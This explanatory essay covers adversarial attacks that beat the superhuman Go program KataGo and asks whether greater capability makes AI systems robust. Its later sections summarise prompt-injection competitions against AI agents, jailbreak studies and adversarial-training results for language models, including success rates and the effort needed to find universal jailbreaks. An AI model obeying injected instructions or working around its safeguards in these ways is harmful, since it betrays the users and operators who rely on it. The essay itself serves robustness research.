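# What exploits of superhuman game AIs imply for the robustness of capable AI

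## How superhuman Go programs were beaten

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one, and the programs that followed it play far better than any human. In 2022 researchers from MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, the non-profit institute FAR AI and elsewhere trained a program to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. Their program beat KataGo almost every time, although it plays so poorly that human beginners can beat it.

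Researchers call such a program an adversarial policy. It is trained only to make one particular opponent, called the victim, fail through legal moves, rather than to play well in general. The work drew attention outside Go because many hoped that AI systems with good average-case performance (good results against the opponents or inputs they ordinarily meet) would also be robust, meaning that they hold up when someone searches for their worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the final version of the team's paper, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain that they picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a large margin, and because Go is a contest, a strong program should already be able to handle opponents trying to beat it.

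### The rules that matter

The players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board.

Go players call a group alive if it encloses two separate empty points. Such a group is normally safe for good, since the opponent cannot fill both points at once. A dead group can neither reach that state nor escape, so the opponent can capture it when necessary. Strong players often leave dead groups on the board because capturing them would waste moves. Much of the skill in Go lies in telling living groups from dead ones long before any capture.

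A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then gets one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds, and White gets a few extra points (6.5 in the team's tests) for moving second. Human players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs can't do this, so they need a mechanical rule. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, the ruleset used most often in KataGo's training. Under these rules, a stray stone inside enemy territory is removed only if the surrounding group would survive even if its owner never played another move. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stone of the other color. A few stray stones can therefore cancel a very large territory, and the first exploit of KataGo depended on this.

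### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a design that closely follows AlphaZero, one of DeepMind's successors to AlphaGo. KataGo is built around a neural network with two main outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to each possible move, higher for moves that are likely to be good. The value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo can play from the policy output alone, without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked is about as strong as a weak professional when it plays this way.

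Tree search adds the looking ahead. KataGo grows a tree of possible continuations from the position on the board, and at each step down the tree it follows the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

V(c) + k × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimate over all the positions explored beyond that move, and P(c) is the probability that the policy output gave it. N is the number of times the search has gone through any of the available moves, n(c) is the number of times it has gone through that move, and k is a constant, which Wu set at 1.1. The first term favors moves that have looked good so far, and the second favors moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. When the search arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result changes the averages higher up the tree. Each position examined is one visit. When KataGo has used up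 its visits, it generally plays the move it explored most.

The network plays better with more visits per move. The team estimates that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above that of the world's top player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97% of games. Most of the experiments below used 4,096 visits.

KataGo learned by playing against itself using the search just described, starting with random moves and no human games. From those games, the network learned to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the next round of training. Wu's first full run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Later runs, including one on computers lent by volunteers, went much further, and the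 network that Wang and colleagues attacked had been trained on some 57 million games. Nearly all of its training data came from games between versions of itself, so it had little practice with the kinds of positions that such games seldom produce.

### How the team trained an attacker

During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage is gray-box access, which means it can run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but cannot see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this access. The victim is also frozen, so it learns nothing from the games it loses, which is realistic for software that a developer trains once and then ships.

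The training procedure is KataGo's own with a few changes. The adversary plays against the frozen KataGo and never against itself, which the team calls victim-play. It learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, it would come to imitate KataGo, and a good imitation would win about half its games at best.

The adversary's search also had to change. Ordinary tree search in self-play assumes that the opponent chooses moves just as the searcher does, which is true only when the opponent is a copy. So whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where it is KataGo's turn, it draws the reply from KataGo's policy output. This use of gray-box access lets the adversary look for moves that work against KataGo even though they would be bad against a sensible opponent. The model of KataGo is imperfect because it leaves out KataGo's own search. The team also built a version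 that runs KataGo's full search at each of these positions. That version predicts KataGo better but takes far more compute, and the main results come from the simpler method.

The adversary's network began with random weights, and a random player loses to KataGo nearly every time, which leaves it with few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against a series of opponents from KataGo's public archive, which holds snapshots of the network from throughout its training. The adversary first faced an early, weaker snapshot and moved on to a later one once it won more than half its games. For the second and stronger of the team's two adversaries, the curriculum continued after the newest network, with KataGo's visits rising in stages from one to 131,072 per move. For most of that increase, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

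The team did not want to count simply building a better Go program as an attack on KataGo, so they tracked how much computation the adversary used compared with KataGo. They also looked for non-transitivity, the pattern in rock-paper-scissors where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary, then the adversary's wins must come from something peculiar to KataGo.

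### The pass attack

Training the first adversary took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100), or 0.13% of the team's estimate for training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary walls off one corner and lets KataGo have nearly everything else. It then places a few stones in KataGo's area that any human would call dead, and passes. KataGo also passes, which ends the game. The adversary scores its whole corner because there are no KataGo stones in it, but neither player scores the empty points in KataGo's much larger area because they connect to the adversary's stray stones.

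Wang and colleagues checked that KataGo was losing because it passed. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last stone, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every game. On average, one move before losing by 86 points, it predicted that it would win by about 135.

Some Go players did not accept this as a real exploit, because under human rules the stray stones would be removed and KataGo would have won easily. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's account for general readers, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) concede that the trick works only under computer scoring, but argue that it is still interesting because KataGo has no built-in notion of how humans play. The team's 2023 paper adds that KataGo had trained under these rules and that the team had switched off its optional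 settings for human-style play, so KataGo lost at the game it was set up to play. The pass attack is still weak evidence about superhuman play, because a little search defeats it. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move, and the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits.

The team then wrote a fix into KataGo's code. The patched program may not pass while it still has a legal move outside territory that is unconditionally its own. Against this version, the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games. The patch did little harm to KataGo's general strength. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search. But the patch also created a small weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side plays first loses its stones, so the right move is to pass, but the patched KataGo has to play. The team trained another adversary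 that learned to set up these standoffs.

### The cyclic attack

Running the same training against the patched KataGo produced a much more serious attack. The new adversary induces KataGo to build one very large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then wins by capturing it instead of relying on passing. This is called the cyclic attack because of the group's shape.

The adversary learned this gradually. A Go expert on the team read sample games from successive stages of its training. At around 220 million training steps, it was capturing big groups that had run short of liberties among many loose stones. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At about 270 million steps, the adversary began to rely mainly on rings. It didn't start beating the searching versions consistently until close to 500 million steps, and by then more moves separated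 KataGo's fatal mistake from the capture.

The finished adversary, using 600 visits per move, had these results:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |

People usually quote the figure in the last row. It also rules out the patch as the cause of the weakness, because the original program did no better. Far larger search budgets lowered the adversary's win rate, but not below half.

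Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, which the 2023 paper puts at 14% of the computation spent on KataGo. That share rests on a deliberately low estimate for KataGo of 15,881 GPU-days. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, raised the estimate to 21,681 GPU-days to account for the heavier search in KataGo's later training, which lowers the share to about 10%. An earlier snapshot of the adversary, trained with a little over half the computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained on about one million games, under 2% of KataGo's total, but those games took a lot of computation because many were played against a heavily searching KataGo.

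*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows one of the adversary's wins from start to finish. A patched KataGo using 1,600 visits plays Black, and the adversary plays White. The adversary makes poor moves from the outset, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary starts on a square of four stones in one part of the board, a group that is dead by any normal judgment. Elsewhere it plays near the edges, and KataGo takes control of the center.

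At move 74 White begins to use its "dead" stones. KataGo's stones surround them, but over the next hundred moves or so White slowly surrounds KataGo's stones in turn, leaving KataGo with an isolated group that forms a closed loop, a shape rare in ordinary games. The group is in danger, but KataGo has plenty of time to save it and would still win by a huge margin if it did. The team's expert judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might find the necessary move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. At move 189 White closes the last way out, and KataGo can no longer save the group. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

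KataGo's estimates typically give no warning of a loss. Wang and colleagues report that in most of the games KataGo loses, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. Sometimes the estimate swings instead. In another game on the website, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, it was 91% at move 248 and below 1% at move 250. It returned to above 99% at move 254, then was below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on move 273. The adversary's estimates change slowly and are less confident than KataGo's.

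### Games against humans

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time, but it lost both its games against Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang also beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points each time, according to *Human games*, the website's page on these matches. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games against the public and finished with a beginner's rank of around 17 kyu.

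One weakness of this test is that the adversary's search needs a model of its opponent, and in Wang's games it used KataGo to model a human. The team doubts that a better model would have changed the outcome, because the adversary often does badly even against versions of KataGo it didn't train on. This is a guess, but it is reasonable, and the size of the margins supports it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur (6 dan) on the team, studied the adversary's game records and worked out how to play the attack without computer help during games. The player sets up a small group for the program to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring of the program's stones, making the capture certain before the program defends. The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine beat KataGo this way at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since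 used the attack against several other leading programs. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the server. In the remaining game the attack still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave the same program handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With a nine-stone handicap, Black has nine stones on the board before White moves, and a top human player given that start would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded a ring of the program's stones, but the enclosure had so many defects that the program could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, and by move 227 it had lost the group and resigned.

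## What "superhuman" and "robust" mean, and how they differ

KataGo is rated hundreds of points above the best human, yet it lost to Pelrine, an amateur who had given it a nine-stone handicap. Both can be true because a rating measures how a player does against the opponents it usually meets, and Pelrine chose a way of playing that those opponents almost never use.

### Average case and worst case

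Let u(P, Q) be the average result that a program P gets against an opponent Q over many games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, u is simply P's win rate. Average-case performance is the expected value of u when the opponent comes from some ordinary population D, such as the players on a Go server:

average-case performance of P = E[u(P, Q)], with Q drawn from D

Robustness is the lowest value that u takes over a set S of opponents:

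robustness of P = min u(P, Q), over all Q in S

If the set S held every possible opponent, it would include a perfect player, and every existing program would score close to zero. Researchers therefore restrict S to opponents that could realistically turn up, such as those someone could train on a modest budget. As long as S includes the ordinary opponents in D, a program's robustness can't be higher than its average-case performance, but it can be far lower.

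Suppose a program always loses once a certain kind of position arises. Against ordinary opponents, that happens in one game in 1,000, and the program wins 95% of the rest. The flaw lowers its overall win rate to 0.999 × 0.95, or 94.9%, a drop of about a tenth of a percentage point, or three or four rating points. Over a 1,000-game test, the flaw would be expected to turn about one win into a loss, while luck alone typically shifts the number of wins by about seven, so the test would almost certainly miss the flaw.

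Now suppose the program meets an opponent who is too weak to win in any other way but can produce that position in 97 games out of 100. The program wins the other three, so its win rate drops from 94.9% to 3%. The program hasn't changed, but the opponent has raised the frequency of the bad position from 0.1% to 97%.

The 0.1% in this example is close to an estimate that David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong. Wu estimated that large ring-shaped groups, excluding those already safe for some other reason, probably arise in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The estimate is an informed guess, not a count. In support, Wu pointed out that KataGo's judgment of such positions changed dramatically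 within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its training games started from them, which suggests that they had been much rarer before.

### Exploitability

Game theorists have a standard measure of the worst case, called exploitability. It is the amount by which the best possible opponent can beat a fixed policy, over and above the fair value of the game. For this purpose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The fair value v is the best result that a perfect player can guarantee against every opponent:

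v = max over P of [min over Q of u(P, Q)]

exploitability of P = v − min over Q of u(P, Q)

With White's compensation set at 6.5 points, Go can't end in a tie, so one color must win under perfect play, though nobody knows which. If the players draw colors at random, each has the favored color half the time, so v is 0.

KataGo lost 97% of its games to the cyclic adversary, so its average result was 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × (−1) = −0.94, and its exploitability is at least 0 − (−0.94) = 0.94. The maximum is 1, for a player that some opponent can beat every time. The 0.94 is a lower bound because a better adversary may exist. Tseng and colleagues note that any adversarial policy provides such a bound.

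Exploitability is a poor way to compare programs in a game as complex as Go. The best possible opponent knows the fixed policy completely and has unlimited computation, so it needs to find only one line of play in which the policy goes wrong. Every existing program almost certainly has such lines. Exploitability would therefore be near 1 for strong and weak programs alike, and KataGo's would have been near 1 even before anyone discovered the cyclic attack. In practice, the difficulty of finding an opponent that wins matters more.

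### The attacker's cost

Tseng and colleagues propose a measure of that difficulty, which they call training-compute robustness. The victim uses a fixed amount of computation, I, on each move. Its p-level training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that uses no more than I per move and beats the victim at least a fraction 1 − p of the time. Without the per-move limit, an attacker could win by taking an equally good program and letting it search for longer than the victim.

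The minimum covers every training method the researchers are willing to consider, including settings that nobody has tried, so experiments can only give an upper bound on it. Since the cyclic adversary wins 97% of its games while searching far less than KataGo does, KataGo's 3%-level robustness is at most 2,223 GPU-days, the compute used to train the adversary.

The figure of 2,223 GPU-days is hard to interpret on its own, because it is far beyond most hobbyists but small for a large AI company. Tseng and colleagues also report the attack's compute as a fraction of the compute used to train the victim. Anyone who repeats a program's training can produce an equal and win about half their games against it. An attacker who uses much more compute than the original developers may simply produce a better player, whose wins would reveal no particular flaw. The cyclic adversary used about a tenth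 as much compute as KataGo, too little to train a stronger program by KataGo's own methods.

The team also tested a version of KataGo that they had trained against a series of attackers. The original KataGo, an ordinary strong opponent, used 77% as much training compute as this victim and beat it in 66% of games. One of the team's adversaries used only 5% as much but won 81%, although the victim had a smaller search budget in those games, 512 visits per move instead of 4,096.

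The measure also depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can copy the victim's weights already has an equal opponent, so the 50%-level figure for that attacker is zero. Tseng and colleagues concentrate on gray-box access, as in the original attack. They also define two other kinds of robustness. Human-robustness is about whether the system ever fails where an ordinarily skilled human would reliably have done much better. Inference-compute robustness is about how quickly a victim's results improve when it computes for longer during play.

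Comparing the two players' training compute can mislead when the victim's training was short. The team built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, and trained it for only 563 GPU-days. The adversary that beats it in 78% of games took 2,632 GPU-days in total, more than four times as much. That ratio alone doesn't show that the adversary wins through stronger play. Most of its compute went into the original cyclic adversary, which the team then adapted to the new victim, and the adapted version also wins by capturing a ring. Knowing how the winner does against other opponents helps tell an exploit from stronger play in a case like this.

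### Why non-transitivity matters

Ratings rest on the assumption that skill carries over from one opponent to the next. If one player is rated d points above another, the standard Elo formula predicts that the higher-rated player will win this share of their games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

By this formula, a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. KataGo at 4,096 visits is more than 600 points above the best human. The cyclic adversary plays like a beginner against humans, but if its wins against KataGo reflected general skill, it would be over 1,200 points above the best human and would almost never lose to anyone.

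This is an extreme case of non-transitivity. Mild cases occur among human players because some styles are awkward for particular opponents, but they don't let beginners beat world champions, so the adversary's wins point to a flaw in KataGo.

By the same reasoning, even a low win rate can point to an exploit. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team that trained the adversary reported that the adversary also wins 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, which it never trained against. A human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated player would have a rating of about 3245, which is in the top 250 worldwide. The adversary loses to weak amateurs, so even its few wins are evidence of a flaw in ELF OpenGo.

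### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

Pelrine's wins created a similar cycle that includes humans. Pelrine, a strong amateur, beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would be expected to beat Pelrine. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that people should no longer call KataGo superhuman, since strong human players can beat the strongest programs. The post acknowledges that most readers could not do this themselves, because the method requires good basic Go skills, but it gives instructions for those who have them.

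The post originally said that Go had been "unsolved", and several readers objected. Technically, a game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play. No one had done that for full-size Go, so the new attack could not undo it. The author replied that AI researchers often use "solved" loosely to mean that programs have become superhuman, but agreed to change the title.

Another reader objected to the framing, arguing that humans had merely carried out a strategy found by a computer. The attack came from a training process much like KataGo's own, using something like 7% to 14% of the computation spent on KataGo. The author compared this to preparing for a chess match against Magnus Carlsen. A player who uses a computer to find a refutation of one of Carlsen's openings, and wins with it, has still beaten Carlsen. People win games by knowing things their opponents don't, and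 the match score doesn't depend on where that knowledge came from. The reader answered that for the comparison to hold, the player would need unlimited access to a simulation of Carlsen and would have to query it millions of times, and that it would then be borderline whether the player was really the one who beat him.

Much of this disagreement is about who deserves the credit, which has little bearing on how reliable KataGo is, because KataGo lost to the same moves regardless of who thought of them. The effort needed to find an attack is relevant, since it affects how likely anyone is to find one, but the search needs to be done only once. After Pelrine worked out the method, other players could learn it from a written description.

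But giving up the word, as the post proposes, would leave people without a simple way to say that KataGo outplays every human in ordinary games. Two people close to the work have tried to qualify the term instead. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, from July 2024, Adam Gleave of FAR AI said that he had wrestled with the question and that the team had begun to write "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

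Wu's wording is the more exact of the two because it matches the distinction between average and worst-case performance. Typical results depend on the opponent, and KataGo typically lost to Pelrine.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in a best-of-three match in Seoul. The result is weaker evidence against "superhuman on average" than it first seems, because the second game, which Shin won, was a handicap game, according to a South Korean newspaper report, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). The same report says Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that he was the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had done so years earlier with the cyclic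 attack.

Shin had a two-stone handicap throughout, which is worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. The clock also favored Shin:

| | Shin Jin-seo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Main time | 5 hours per game | No overall limit |
| Time per move | 30 seconds once the main time ran out | At most 20 seconds |
| Thinking on the opponent's time | Allowed | Not allowed |

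*Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course from the Go teaching site Go Magic, explains that the organizers chose the match's handicap and time limits to give both sides a roughly equal chance, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

KataGo won the first game easily after surprising Shin with an early move, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin won the second by 4.5 points, although he thought at one point that he had lost, and the third by 11.5. He had an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese report based partly on South Korea's Yonhap news agency. Such estimates normally assume that both sides will play equally well from then on. KataGo still won one of the three games against the best human player in the world,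 even though Shin had the same two-stone head start.

Even so, Shin did better than most people expected. According to the same report, Yonhap thought one win would have counted as a success, and the *Chosun Ilbo* newspaper noted that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and KataGo might have played better with more time. But the match suggests that the gap in ordinary play between KataGo and the best human is about two stones, which is large by professional standards but small enough for a human to win with a head start.

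Observers saw no sign of the cyclic attack or the other known exploits in Shin's wins. Shin planned to avoid complicated fighting, where KataGo is strongest, and keep the lead from the handicap. In the third game the two sides mostly competed for territory, and Shin won by turning a strong position at the top and center of the board into points.

Shin opened the second game with Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a long and intricate corner sequence that was once a known weak spot of Go programs. By 2023, however, developers had countermeasures for it, and the team behind the cyclic attack no longer considered it a way to beat top programs consistently. According to 羊城晚报, Shin chose it because a long standard sequence fills up part of the board, which left KataGo less room to make up its deficit.

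Shin, the strongest human player, needed a two-stone handicap and favorable time controls to be competitive. Pelrine, an amateur, used the attack to beat KataGo after giving it nine stones. In ordinary play Pelrine would need a larger handicap than Shin, so the attack was worth more than eleven stones, the difference between receiving two and giving nine. That win was a single game, but a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have done the same against several versions of KataGo.

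Pelrine and Shin played different versions of KataGo. Pelrine's was from early 2023, and the program has since had years of further training, some of it on cyclic positions. Shin never tried the attack, so the 2026 match doesn't show how well the newer version would have defended against it.

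## Does greater capability bring robustness?

KataGo's defeats come from a single game, and it takes a further argument to draw conclusions from them about language models and other AI systems. Wang and colleagues sketch one in their paper on the attacks, and FAR AI developed it in a longer essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Set out in steps, the argument is:

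1. Go is a favorable setting for robustness. An attacker has few legal moves, one player's gain is the other's loss, and programs train against an opponent that is trying to win.
2. KataGo was far above human strength.
3. An adversary that was cheap to train and weak at Go still beat it.
4. Other capable AI systems are no better placed to resist attack.
5. Therefore capability alone does not make an AI system robust.

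The conclusion could mean that robustness does not improve as AI systems become more capable. It could also mean, more weakly, that robustness may improve, but too slowly to keep attackers out, or only when developers work on it directly. The defeat of one program, KataGo, can refute the claim that enough capability guarantees robustness, but it can't show how fast robustness changes as capability grows. Defending the stronger claim requires evidence from many systems at different levels of capability.

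### Is Go a favorable setting?

An attacker in Go has at most 362 options each turn (361 points and a pass), while someone attacking a language model can type anything. Because Go is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), holding up against opponents is a Go program's whole purpose but only one of a chatbot's many aims. KataGo also practiced constantly against an opponent through self-play, whereas an image classifier usually learns from a fixed set of photographs.

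There were also theoretical reasons for optimism. Wang and colleagues note that idealized forms of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make rock-paper-scissors cycles rare at KataGo's level.

But a single mistake matters more in Go than in many other tasks. The life of a large group can depend on an exact count of liberties many moves ahead, and one wrong answer can lose the game. FAR AI acknowledges in its essay that KataGo is known to have trouble with positions that need careful counting. A system that writes summaries or recommends films can make many small errors without much harm, so an attacker has less to gain from finding a single blind spot.

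This objection weakens the premise but does not refute it. Go makes robustness easier through the way programs train and the limits on what an attacker can do, but a single mistake can lose the game. Some of the jobs that companies now give to AI systems carry a similar risk. A program that can send money or delete files may also have no chance to correct an error.

### How weak and cheap was the attacker?

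KataGo was far above human strength in ordinary games, which is enough for the argument. The compute used to train the adversary was small only relative to KataGo's, and gray-box access to a frozen opponent made up for the adversary's weakness at Go.

Attackers have the same advantage over any AI model they can download and run. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can watch for repeated attacks, close accounts and change the model. The argument from Go therefore applies most directly to models with public weights.

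### Might general systems be different?

Generalizing from KataGo to other systems is the most debatable step in the argument. KataGo was trained only on Go, and it has no way to represent the possibility that an opponent who plays absurd moves for a hundred turns might be setting a trap. A language model has learned from text about fraud, trickery and attacks on language models, so it could in principle recognize that something is wrong and then stop or ask about it.

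Many people expected more capable models to be more robust. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, recalled people thinking that slightly smarter models might understand their situation well enough that nobody could get harmful answers out of them. He had not yet seen evidence that this was the main source of improvement.

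In 2023, the only language models available as evidence were still worse than people at many tasks. FAR AI's essay cited Ziegler and colleagues' finding that a language model remained exploitable even after considerable training against attacks. It is now much harder to attribute such failures to limited capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that leading models had passed PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%. The institute had also found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

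These failures still differ from KataGo's. KataGo made mistakes at Go, the task at which it was superhuman, whereas a model tricked into answering a forbidden biology question may answer it correctly. Its mistake is choosing to answer, and skill in biology need not help it avoid that. A closer match to KataGo is a model that is doing a job for a user when an attacker makes it do something else.

### Larger language models under attack

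Developers have made language models more capable partly by making them larger. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, several of them at FAR AI, tested whether size also makes models harder to fool. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

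Most tests were classification tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam, a film review is positive, or one word is longer than another. The attacker added some short text to the input to make the model answer wrongly. The attack success rate was the share of the model's initially correct answers that became wrong after the attack. Excluding answers that were already wrong keeps a lack of skill from looking like a lack of robustness.

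Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed, except that larger chat models were steadily more robust in tests of whether they would refuse harmful requests. Those models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it.

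Training the models on attacks improved robustness far more reliably than making them larger. In each round of this adversarial training, the researchers generated new attacks against the current model and trained it to answer them correctly. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. In one of the spam tests, adversarial training with 0.001% of the computation used in the model's original training cut the success rate of a given attack from 50% to under 10%. A fiftyfold increase in model size had not reliably improved robustness on the same task.

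Larger models needed fewer rounds of this training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation. They also coped better with small changes to the attack. After training on attacks at the end of the input, they kept most of their protection when the hostile text appeared slightly earlier. But no model of any size was reliably protected when the text came at the very beginning.

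These experiments support the weak conclusion and count against the strong one. It is unclear how far the pattern extends, because the models were small by current standards and most only sorted text into two categories.

### Attacks on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, read files, send messages or make purchases. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that lead the agent to break its rules or abandon its task. The attack is indirect if the instructions are hidden in something the agent reads while doing its task, such as a web page or an email.

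*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 leading models, in 44 simulated workplaces. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Participants got every model to carry out every type of forbidden behavior at least once.

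The researchers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per behavior, the attacks made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of cases. With ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the competition.

Zou and colleagues compared each model's vulnerability with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to break, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored much better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. Using data from the competition, the UK AI Security Institute calculated that GPQA scores account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness between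 models (R² = 0.097).

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports nearly the same figure from a later competition, a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success. GPQA scores again account for about a tenth of the variation in attack success. If capability and robustness were unrelated, a correlation that large would still occur by chance about 30% of the time.

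The competition's individual results suggest that a model's family and training recipe affect its robustness more than its raw capability does, as the organizers concluded. Among three Anthropic models, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most capable, Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3% against the smallest and least capable, Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks therefore succeeded between two and three times as often against the least capable of the three as against the most capable. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the competition, succeeded 8.5% of the time, 17 times as often as those on Claude Opus 4.5.

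*INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for indirect attacks, supports the same conclusion. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 41.9% for a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. Only 8.4% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but under attack it completed 52.6% of its tasks, down from 75.0%. An attacker who cannot take control of an agent may still stop it from completing its tasks.

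*AgentPerturb* (2026) used newer models and a different kind of test. It measured how far ten models' scores fell when researchers disturbed the agents' interactions in controlled ways. If a model scored C normally and P under disturbance, its loss was

100 × (C − P) / C

Dividing by C keeps weak models from appearing robust merely because their scores had less room to fall. The three most capable models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) lost less than half as much on average as the other seven. But the overall trend was weak and not statistically significant, and a model's rank on one of the two benchmarks barely predicted its rank on the other.

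None of these studies is good evidence that capability has no effect. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant by the usual standard, so a moderate effect would often go undetected. In all three correlations, more capable models tended to be more robust. This may partly be because the companies with the most capable models can also afford the most work on defenses. The comparison within the Claude family partly avoids this problem, and capability seemed to help a little in that comparison.

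### The effort needed to break safeguards

An attack's success rate depends on how hard people try, so some testers measure the effort instead. The UK AI Security Institute records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The experts needed 10 minutes and an already public technique for one model, but for another released six months later they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new technique. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

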